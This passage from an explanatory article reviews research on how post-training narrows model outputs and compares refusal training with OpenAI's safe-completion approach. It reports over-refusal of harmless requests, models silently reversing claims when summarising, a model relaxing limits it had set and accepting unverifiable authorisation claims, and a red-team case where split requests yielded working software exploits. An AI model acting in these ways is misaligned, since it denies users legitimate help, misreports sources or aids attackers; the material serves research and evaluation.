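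Suppose a traveller asks whether to fix an itinerary, and the original model recommends a fixed plan 60% of the time and a flexible one 40% of the time. The reward is 1.0 for the fixed plan and 1.1 for the flexible one. At β = 10, the gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the flexible plan by e, or about 2.7, which raises its probability to 64%. At β = 50, the multiplier is about 148 and the probability is 99%, so the model almost always recommends the flexible plan even though the raters may have barely cared which one it recommended.

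Answers with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities they had before training. If raters like a stock refusal and a specific explanation equally, and the original model gives the stock refusal nine times as often, the trained model will too. If raters like the stock refusal slightly more, it can displace the explanation. But the formula treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't explain why a model would give the same refusal to requests about burglary and forgery, and it implies nothing about hidden states.

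Reward training can make a model give the same answer to many different prompts, even when it isn't trained towards a fixed answer. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes early Anthropic models that often gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question. The researchers blamed too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of prompts that asked for help.

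### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 through three kinds of post-training. The Think models began with SFT on about 2.3 million examples of reasoning from two teacher models. The SFT data for the Instruct models came from a broader mix of sources. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

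The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summarising, coding, writing stories and discussing contested values. They measured variety in four ways:

- how many different word sequences the answers contained
- how far apart the answers were in meaning, according to a separate embedding model
- how often the answers contradicted one another
- the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct answers by applying the formula for effective rank to their similarities

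The Vendi score is 1 if all 16 answers are alike and 16 if they have nothing in common. All four measures use the finished text, so they can't show whether the model's hidden states have become less varied.

The table shows changes in semantic diversity, the second measure, as a percentage of the base model's level and averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
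|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Instruct's SFT started from the Think model, which had just lost 62% of its variety, and restored some of it. SFT can therefore narrow or widen the range of a model's answers, depending on the data and the starting point. Karouzos and colleagues think the number of sources matters most, but the two datasets also differ in other ways.

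The RL-Zero models gave varied answers but performed much worse than Think and Instruct. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Their stories were as varied as the base model's, but a judge model rated them no better. It preferred Think's and Instruct's stories more than 97% of the time.

A model can also repeat the same ideas in different words. On story prompts, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Studies of refusals often count distinct phrases, a method that would not have detected this drop in varied meaning.

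Reasoning before answering doesn't seem to cause the narrowing. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer directly, diversity recovered little or not at all on most tasks. Their figures show an exception for summarising. For one set of texts, semantic diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got worse, so some of the extra variety may come from mistakes.

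Less varied answers don't imply less varied hidden states. In Tülu 3.1, effective rank rose during SFT and DPO, the two stages in which a different model, Instruct, lost most of the variety in its answers relative to the base model. Nobody has made both measurements on the same model.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas

A model that stops making mistakes will give less varied answers. Suppose it answers a problem 16 times. Eight answers are correct and use the same method, and the other eight each make a different error. If training removes the errors, variety falls sharply but no correct method is lost.

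Karouzos and colleagues separated real narrowing from the removal of errors by measuring semantic diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both for all answers and for only the correct ones. For example, if diversity fell by 0.20 among all answers and by 0.12 among correct ones, they would attribute 60% of the loss to real narrowing and the rest to the removal of errors.

Real narrowing made up 83% of the loss of varied answers on a test of following precise instructions and 57% to 64% on maths. On two coding tests it made up 38% and less than 10%. Much of the overall loss is therefore an improvement, though the share depends heavily on the task.

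Less variety among correct answers is a practical disadvantage because many systems sample several answers and take the most common one, which works best when the samples' errors differ. On a set of algebra problems, one RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning both solved about 49% on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting among 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

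The researchers couldn't split the loss of variety on contested questions, because those questions have no answer key. That loss was among the largest, at 78% for Think on PRISM, a set of conversations that includes value-laden topics. The researchers also can't tell from their measures which views disappeared. They didn't vary the amount of safety data, so they can't say how much of the loss came from safety training.

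### Taking the safety data out

A model can be trained on a lot of safety data and still give varied answers. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured how often a model's repeated answers to a question all had the same meaning, using questions about common misconceptions from the TruthfulQA test. This happened on 1.0% of questions for the Qwen3-14B base model and 28.5% after post-training. For Tülu 3, whose SFT data includes many safety examples, the figure was 0.5%. But few misconceptions are dangerous to discuss, so the test could miss a loss of variety on sensitive subjects.

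One experiment does isolate safety data, though it measured how accurately models report views they disagree with, not how varied their answers are. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses 940 pairs of documents that present a claim as the finding of a large study. One document in each pair makes a claim that models usually accept, and the other makes the opposite claim in the same format. A model asked to summarise them should report both claims. The faithfulness gap is the percentage of summaries that are faithful for accepted claims minus the percentage for rejected ones.

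Zahraei and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B with the Tülu 3 recipe, with and without its safety data.

| Measure | SFT with safety data | SFT without | DPO with safety data | DPO without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness gap (points) | 9.7 | 8.7 | 21.8 | 20.2 |
| Safety score | 88.2 | 49.6 | 80.1 | 48.4 |
| General ability score | 67.4 | 59.5 | 64.3 | 59.1 |

Safety data had little effect on the overall gap. Removing this data improved faithfulness on subjects such as health misinformation and social bias (by 7.5 points after DPO) but slightly reduced it on factual and mathematical claims. Zahraei and colleagues call safety data a main cause of unfaithful summaries on the sensitive subjects. They may be right, but a gap of 20.2 points remained without any safety data, which suggests that most of the problem comes from other parts of post-training.

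In the last row, the models trained with safety data scored 5 to 8 points higher on general ability, which is the opposite of a safety tax. Earlier results conflict. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that removing the safety data from SFT left most skills about the same. *The Poison of Alignment* (Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues, 2023) found that including refusals in fine-tuning data lowered reasoning and coding scores by 4% to 33%. The effect on general ability probably depends on what else is in the data.

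A model that summarises a document unfaithfully may still have understood it. After SFT, the released 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model summarised 90.9% of the rejected claims on sensitive subjects faithfully and reversed 6.2% without saying so. After DPO, it summarised 36.3% faithfully and reversed 46.9%. The model presumably has to identify a claim correctly to reverse it so often.

An intervention on Gemma-3-27B supports this more directly. Zahraei and colleagues found that the model's hidden states for the two versions of a document differed mainly along one direction. When they removed that direction, the model gave a faithful summary in 11 of 12 cases where it had been unfaithful. The sample is small, but to report the document's content correctly, the model's hidden states must have still contained it.

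### Training toward one side

A model can favour one view and still express another when a user asks. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether training toward one view damages that ability.

They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions such as whether to plan a trip in detail. The questions cover six cultural dimensions, including individualism against collectivism, and each offers two reasonable actions, one for each side. For every dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model to choose the first side and another to choose the second. They then tested all 12 copies on new questions in three ways:

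- Default: which action does the model choose when nobody specifies a side?
- Steerability: does it choose correctly when told to follow one side, and then the other?
- Recognition: can it identify which action expresses each side?

The table gives average percentages for Llama-3.1. The last column follows a second round of training, described below.

| Test | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
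|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50 | 100 | 90 |
| Follows both sides when told | 88 | 0.9 | 95 |
| Recognises both sides | 76 | 11 | 94 |

The first figure must be 50% because every dimension has one copy trained toward each side. The losses were just as large on questions about work and family, which Dierking and colleagues had left out of training. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma-4 showed the same pattern after SFT.

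Weaker training did less damage. With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini's steerability and recognition stayed above 80% at β = 0.5 but fell below 25% at β = 20.

The training answers differed from question to question and shared only a point of view, so they were not many-to-one targets like a stock refusal. Varying the training answers therefore doesn't protect a model's ability to take another side if all the answers take the same side.

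### Unable or unwilling

Dierking and colleagues distinguish between models that can't identify which answer fits the requested view and models that can identify it but refuse to give it. On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed to identify the fitting answer, so refusal to follow the instruction explains only a small share of the failures.

The recognition test doesn't fully separate the two, because it shows the model the same pair of actions as the steering test, in nearly the same prompt. A model with a strong habit of choosing the trained action would fail both tests, and the scores look like the result of such a habit. A model that always chose the trained action would never get both sides right, and random guessing would do so about 25% of the time. Steerability was 0.9% and recognition was 11%, both well below the rate for random guessing.

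The model's free-form answers also suggest that much of the distinction survived. A judge model scored them from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 fully expresses the requested view. When told to argue against the side favoured in training, Llama-3.1 scored 6.28 before training and 5.12 afterwards. Its answers expressed the requested view less fully after training but still leaned towards it on average, even though by then the model almost never chose that side in the multiple-choice test.

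The second round of training is the strongest evidence that the ability was recoverable. Dierking and colleagues trained the damaged models again, using only recognition questions about the actions from the original training questions. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, although none of the new examples asked the model to follow a view. Both also recovered on work and family questions. The default barely moved in most copies, so the models could express the other side again while still favouring the trained one. In the earlier table's terms, the distinction seems to have been unused more than erased.

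Some of the recovery may be new learning, since both scores ended higher than they started. The researchers also acknowledge that the recognition and steering prompts are similar enough for practice on one to help with the other. They didn't train a probe on the hidden states or measure how quickly a model without the original ability would learn from the same questions.

The multiple-choice scores also need some caution because they compare the probabilities of the letters A and B, and seven of the 12 copies gave those two letters less than 20% of the total probability after recognition training. The other five copies still had an average steerability of 95%.

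A second experiment, with survey questions, weakens the link between recognition and steerability. The researchers trained Llama-3.1 to answer political questions as either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans would. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so poor recognition can't explain the drop in steerability. Training on recognition questions still raised steerability, to 66%, perhaps because it taught the model to attend to the view named in the prompt.

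### When raters disagree

Dierking and colleagues also tested the formula's prediction that training turns a modest preference into a near-certain answer. They trained reward models on the choices of simulated raters, then used those reward models to train Llama-3.1. At the highest setting, β = 1,000, disagreement from a quarter of the raters had almost no effect on the model's default answers. The model chose the preferred side on 92% of questions when all the raters agreed and on 93% when three quarters did.

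The figure was 70% with a split of 55 to 45. The researchers link this to smaller differences in reward, typically 0.01 or less. But in the formula with β = 1,000, even a difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Another explanation is that the reward models were inconsistent. They gave the majority's side the higher score on only about two thirds of the training questions, so the model may have amplified a preference for the minority's side on the rest.

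Developers can instead specify how often each view should appear. Dierking and colleagues add a penalty for departing from a chosen mix of views, q. If p(s) is the share of answers that express view s under ordinary reward training, the new share is proportional to

p(s)^(1−α) q(s)^α,

where α lies between 0 and 1 and sets the strength of the penalty. In the itinerary example at β = 50, the flexible plan had a share of 99%. With a target of half and half and α = 0.5, its share falls to about 91%, and the fixed plan's rises from 1% to 9%. The relative probabilities of answers within each view stay the same.

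In two early tests, a practical version of this method trained a model toward one side of one dimension while moving its answers on another dimension closer to the chosen mix. The researchers haven't shown that it preserves steerability.

None of these models learned to refuse anything. They trained on a single type of question with answers that always favored one side, while a commercial model learns from many kinds of data at once. The experiments show that training a preference can disable an alternative, but they don't show that refusal training does this.

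### Writing villains

A model that learns to avoid deceit and cruelty might become worse at writing deceitful or cruel characters. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Too Good to be Bad* with 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Each model received a character's profile and a scene, with instructions to play the part. A judge model then deducted points for anything out of character.

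The tested models' average role-play scores were 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. In one scene, two scheming rulers were supposed to manipulate each other. Claude Opus 4.1 had them shout insults and threats, while GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, wrote a tense battle of wits.

Yi and colleagues attribute models' lower scores when playing villains to safety training, but they compared only finished models. Villains may be harder to play regardless of safety training, and the scores can't show how much it contributes without a comparison to a base model or a version trained without safety data.

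The pattern also only partly fits their explanation. Most of the drop came between flawed heroes and egoists, who are selfish but not necessarily malicious. If training against harmful content were the main cause, one would expect a larger drop from egoists to villains. Training models to be agreeable could explain the pattern better. Among villains, the average penalty was also higher for loyalty (3.74) than for cruelty (3.33). The Claude models ranked lower at playing villains than in general conversation, but Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 had the two lowest scores.

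Training for role-play instead of safety gives some evidence that the two conflict. In *Beware of Your Po!* (2025), fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on role-play raised its average role-play score from 21.5 to 27.6 and lowered its safety score from 95.1 to 83.3. But fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data can also weaken refusals, so this doesn't show that good role-play requires less safety. *The Rise of Darkness* (2025) also describes a trade-off between safety and role-play quality, especially for villain characters.

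For a fairer test, researchers would train two copies of the same model, one with safety data and one without, and ask both to play the same villains. They could also ask a recognition question, such as which of two lines a manipulative character would say. This would help show whether a model that plays villains poorly has lost its understanding of them or is reluctant to play them.

### Judging toxicity

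Safety training could also blur the difference between mildly rude and viciously abusive text if a model learns to reject both. The closest evidence concerns the simpler distinction between unsafe and harmless content. *Safe at the Margins* (2025) trained a model to handle toxic content in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. Adding DPO after SFT improved one measure of safety but sharply increased false positives, which the researchers interpret as a weaker ability to distinguish unsafe from harmless content.

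As with over-refusal, a lower threshold could produce the same result, and computing d′ would separate the two explanations. But d′ would not show whether the model could still rank toxic comments by severity. Testing that requires ratings on a scale from the same model before and after safety training.

Work on a much smaller and older model suggests that the underlying knowledge can remain after training. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium produce less toxic text. They traced how the model represented and produced toxicity before training, and found that training had bypassed those capabilities without removing them. A simple change to the trained model made it toxic again.

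## Replacing refusals with partial and safe answers

Most of the alternatives to stock refusals described so far come from experiments on open models. OpenAI adopted an alternative it calls safe-completion training for GPT-5, its main model of 2025. The model learns to help as far as the safety policy allows, and to explain why and suggest something else when it can't help directly. Training therefore maps many requests to many different responses, because a useful suggestion depends on the request.

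### Scoring the answer instead of the request

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how earlier OpenAI models such as o3 learned to refuse. OpenAI first trained them on examples that included reasoning about the written safety policy before the answer. It then used reinforcement learning to reward them for refusing when the prompt called for a refusal.

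Safe-completion training changes both stages. The examples now include three kinds of response: a direct answer to a harmless request, general guidance on a restricted subject, and a refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the reward for an answer is

r = h · s,

where s measures safety and h measures helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. A severe violation of the policy gets an s of 0, a borderline one gets something in between, and full compliance gets 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's wider goals, for example with relevant alternatives. A bare refusal is safe but earns little, so a model that gave the same one to every harmful prompt would do badly on all of them.

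OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity. The old policy called for a refusal if a prompt sought advice on wrongdoing or looked too much like a prompt that did. Under the new policy, whether the model should answer depends on whether the answer would make harm materially easier. For example, a model may outline the well-known methods of car thieves but not give detailed instructions. It should still refuse to give even general information to a user who states a harmful aim.

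### One question under both schemes

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. The question is dual-use because the user could be planning a fireworks display or building a bomb.

o3 took it as a technical problem and gave a full calculation. When the researchers reworded the question to begin "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", o3 replied only that it was sorry but couldn't help. The two versions ask for the same information, and the second doesn't mention hurting anyone either.

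GPT-5 declined to give figures for the first version. It referred the user to fire-safety standards, the manufacturer's data and a licensed professional, and offered a circuit template without numbers.

Some invented scores show how the new reward favours such an answer.

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full calculation | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Stock refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance without figures | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
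| The same guidance with one rough figure | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

Under the older scheme, the full calculation is the best answer if the developer classifies the prompt as acceptable, and the stock refusal is best if not. Under the new scheme, general guidance is better than either.

The last row shows a weakness in the formula. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as strict adherence to the policy, but multiplying the scores lets extra helpfulness make up for a small violation. Squaring s would reduce the last reward to 0.44 and rank the answer without figures first again. How often the problem arises depends on how much a small violation lowers the safety score.

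### Results by intent

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair had the same architecture, pretraining data and general training recipe, and differed only in safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. All four models answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, four times each, and an automatic grader scored the answers. The table shows how the model with safe-completion training compared with its refusal-trained counterpart. Helpfulness is scored from 1 to 4, for safe answers only.

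| Apparent intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | Similar | More than 1 point higher | 10 points higher |

The gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is less impressive than it looks, because a model can raise its score from 1 to 2 just by adding safety advice to a bare refusal. The improvement on dual-use prompts is more informative, because the model became safer without becoming less helpful.

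The same safety policy shaped both the training reward and the automatic safety grades, which could have favoured safe-completion training. Human reviewers provide a more independent check because they judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity without seeing the policy. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. They also rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5's answer more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%.

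### Milder failures

Unsafe answers from safe-completion models tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grader judged 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to be of moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The controlled pair shifted in the same direction, and its two models were about equally safe on these prompts.

The share of unsafe answers that are severe can fall without the model becoming safer. If a model gives ten unsafe answers, four of them severe, and retraining adds ten mild ones, that share falls from 40% to 20%. Yuan and colleagues therefore also measured severity among all answers to the main set of prompts, and found a similar shift toward milder harm. Human reviewers, too, considered fewer answers clearly unsafe. The share was a third lower with safe-completion training in the controlled pair, and half as high for GPT-5 as for o3.

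OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account for general readers, attributes the milder failures to models staying cautious even when they comply. A refusal-trained model, by contrast, gives the whole answer once it classifies a request as acceptable.

### What changed besides the targets

In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training combines different example responses, a reward based on the answer, a graded penalty for violations and credit for useful alternatives. Yuan and colleagues don't test these changes separately, so the varied targets may have contributed little to the gains in safety. GPT-5 and o3 also differ in architecture, training data and general ability.

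Developers could train a third version of the model, judging safety by the answer, as in safe-completion training, but having the model give a stock refusal whenever a full answer would be unsafe. If this version were as safe as the safe-completion model on dual-use prompts, the improvement would come from judging answers instead of requests. Any remaining advantage of the safe-completion model would come from its partial answers and alternatives.

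The refusal-trained models are also only a partial case of many-to-one training. Unlike models trained on DirectRefusal's fixed line of reasoning, o3 reasoned about the particular request, and only its final reply was generic, so the comparison is a weak test of whether uniform targets damage a model. Yuan and colleagues also don't report scores on mathematics or other general abilities.

### Internal states under the two schemes

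Yuan and colleagues didn't measure hidden states, and no published study appears to compare hidden states under the two schemes. It is therefore unknown whether safe-completion training preserves distinctions that refusal training weakens.

o3's written reasoning offers a hint. Before refusing the reworded fireworks question, the model noted that the request concerned the use of an explosive or incendiary device. It had identified the kind of harm and then gave a reply that would have suited any harmful request. Written reasoning isn't the same as a hidden state, but the model computes its later states partly from those words, so information about the harm was available when it wrote the refusal. Its mistake on the original question was also unlike collapse, because it treated two requests for the same information as more different than they were.

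Recent work on hidden states compares reasons for refusing, not training schemes. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) studied three instruction-tuned models and versions of them with additional refusal training. It used 213 matched sets of four prompts, each with one prompt for a knowledge-based refusal, one for a safety-based refusal, and a control for each. At every layer, the hidden states at the end of the prompt were less alike for the two kinds of refusal than for the two controls, so refusing didn't make the states unusually similar. But the study didn't compare refusals for different kinds of harm, where a shared safety refusal would be most likely to make the states harder to tell apart.

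### How developers describe the choice

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells models to follow instructions except in categories that "require refusal or safe completion". OpenAI has thus added the newer approach, safe completion, without abolishing refusals.

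Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly describes considerations for Claude to weigh when making a judgement, but it also lists some things that Claude should never do. In its safety tests, Anthropic counts both a refusal and a safe redirection as harmless.

The rates in the table come from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026). The prompts are single messages in seven languages, covering 16 policy areas. "API" means the model alone, and "app" means the model on claude.ai, where a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) precedes each conversation. The harmful rate is the share of answers to harmful prompts that Anthropic did not count as harmless.

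| Model | Harmful answers, API (%) | Harmful answers, app (%) | Over-refusal, API (%) | Over-refusal, app (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Opus 5 | 3.66 | 1.46 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.54 |
| Fable 5 | 3.06 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Mythos 5 | 2.91 | – | 0.03 | – |

These over-refusal rates are far below those on OR-Bench's hard prompts, but the comparison is unfair because leading models had already refused those prompts. Anthropic has since released the next version of both models, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable keeps strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos.

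The system prompt made every model in the table with both sets of figures less likely to give a harmful answer and more likely to refuse a harmless request. For Opus 5, d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, was about 4.9 without the system prompt and 4.8 with it. For Sonnet 5, it was about 4.4 and 4.6. The system prompt therefore seems to have mainly changed how cautious the models were. Because it left the weights unchanged, developers can adjust the balance between refusing and helping without new training that might affect a model's representations.

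The figures leave out the classifiers that pass some of Fable's requests to a weaker model, which can still answer but has less dangerous knowledge. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it set these safeguards conservatively and that they sometimes catch harmless requests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% two months after the launch to reduce such errors. It continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. In the areas it considers most dangerous, Anthropic evidently doesn't rely on its strongest model to decide how much of an answer is safe.

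### The case for plain refusals

A developer can quickly see that a plain refusal reveals almost nothing, but someone, or more often another model, has to judge whether each detail in a partial answer is safe. During reinforcement learning, a model may also produce kinds of harmful detail that the grader misses, and the reward will then reinforce them. By one measure, NEST's varied answers revealed usable harmful detail slightly more often than stock refusals did.

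In the controlled experiment, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one on malicious prompts about illegal activity, which is a small piece of evidence for this view. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably mild. Still, trying to be helpful is riskier and less beneficial when a user's harmful intent is obvious.

Without the system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 gave more harmful answers than Opus 5, mostly because of prompts about illegal drugs. It tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. In one case, it declined to name a dose for an injection but described how to make the injection safer. Anthropic had seen the same pattern in earlier models. Ending the reply after the refusal would have avoided the problem.

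A refusal would also have withheld advice that might protect someone who was going to inject the drug anyway. Anthropic graded these answers strictly to find as many potential problems as possible, and many of the answers discouraged drug use. Whether they were failures depends partly on how one weighs helping drug users against the risk of making drug use easier.

Partial answers can also be combined into something harmful. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, tried to make Fable 5.1 help reproduce attacks on known software vulnerabilities. In ten sessions, the testers split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without revealing the overall aim. Four of those sessions led to a working attack, but only after a weaker model had supplied critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have achieved similar results alone.

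Any system that assesses one message at a time has this problem, including one that gives only full answers or plain refusals. Each request was acceptable by itself, so a refusal-trained model would have had no reason to decline it. The safeguards did block requests that stated the aim. A better defence would track what a user is assembling over many conversations.

A model with more choices is harder to keep consistent. Anthropic's reviewers found that in long conversations, Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had already set. A model can ask about intent, and Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 does so earlier than its predecessor, for example by asking what a requested item is for before making it. But users can lie, and Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

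Plain refusals are consistent only in their wording. Deciding when to refuse is as hard as before, and o3 decided wrongly in the fireworks example even though it could have given a safe refusal. A partial answer limits the damage from such mistakes, but it reveals a little more when the model would otherwise have refused.

Whether refusals or partial answers reveal less dangerous information depends on the size of those two effects. Suppose 100 people ask dual-use questions, and a refusal-trained model wrongly gives 10 of them a full answer and refuses the rest. A second model gives all 100 a partial answer. If a partial answer contains 5% of the dangerous detail in a full one, the second model reveals half as much as the first. At 15%, it reveals one and a half times as much. Adding up the detail this way also treats 20 fragments as equal to one complete set of instructions, although the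 complete set is probably more dangerous unless someone can combine the fragments. The milder failures that Yuan and colleagues found favour partial answers for dual-use questions, but they don't show which policy is safer for subjects where even a small leak could be catastrophic.

Developers can also keep the decision to refuse and change only what the refusal contains. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model toward explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests it refuses. Similarly, GPT-5's reply about fireworks opened with a refusal and then offered other help. The extra text still needs checking, but it can be specific to the request without containing any part of the answer the user wanted.
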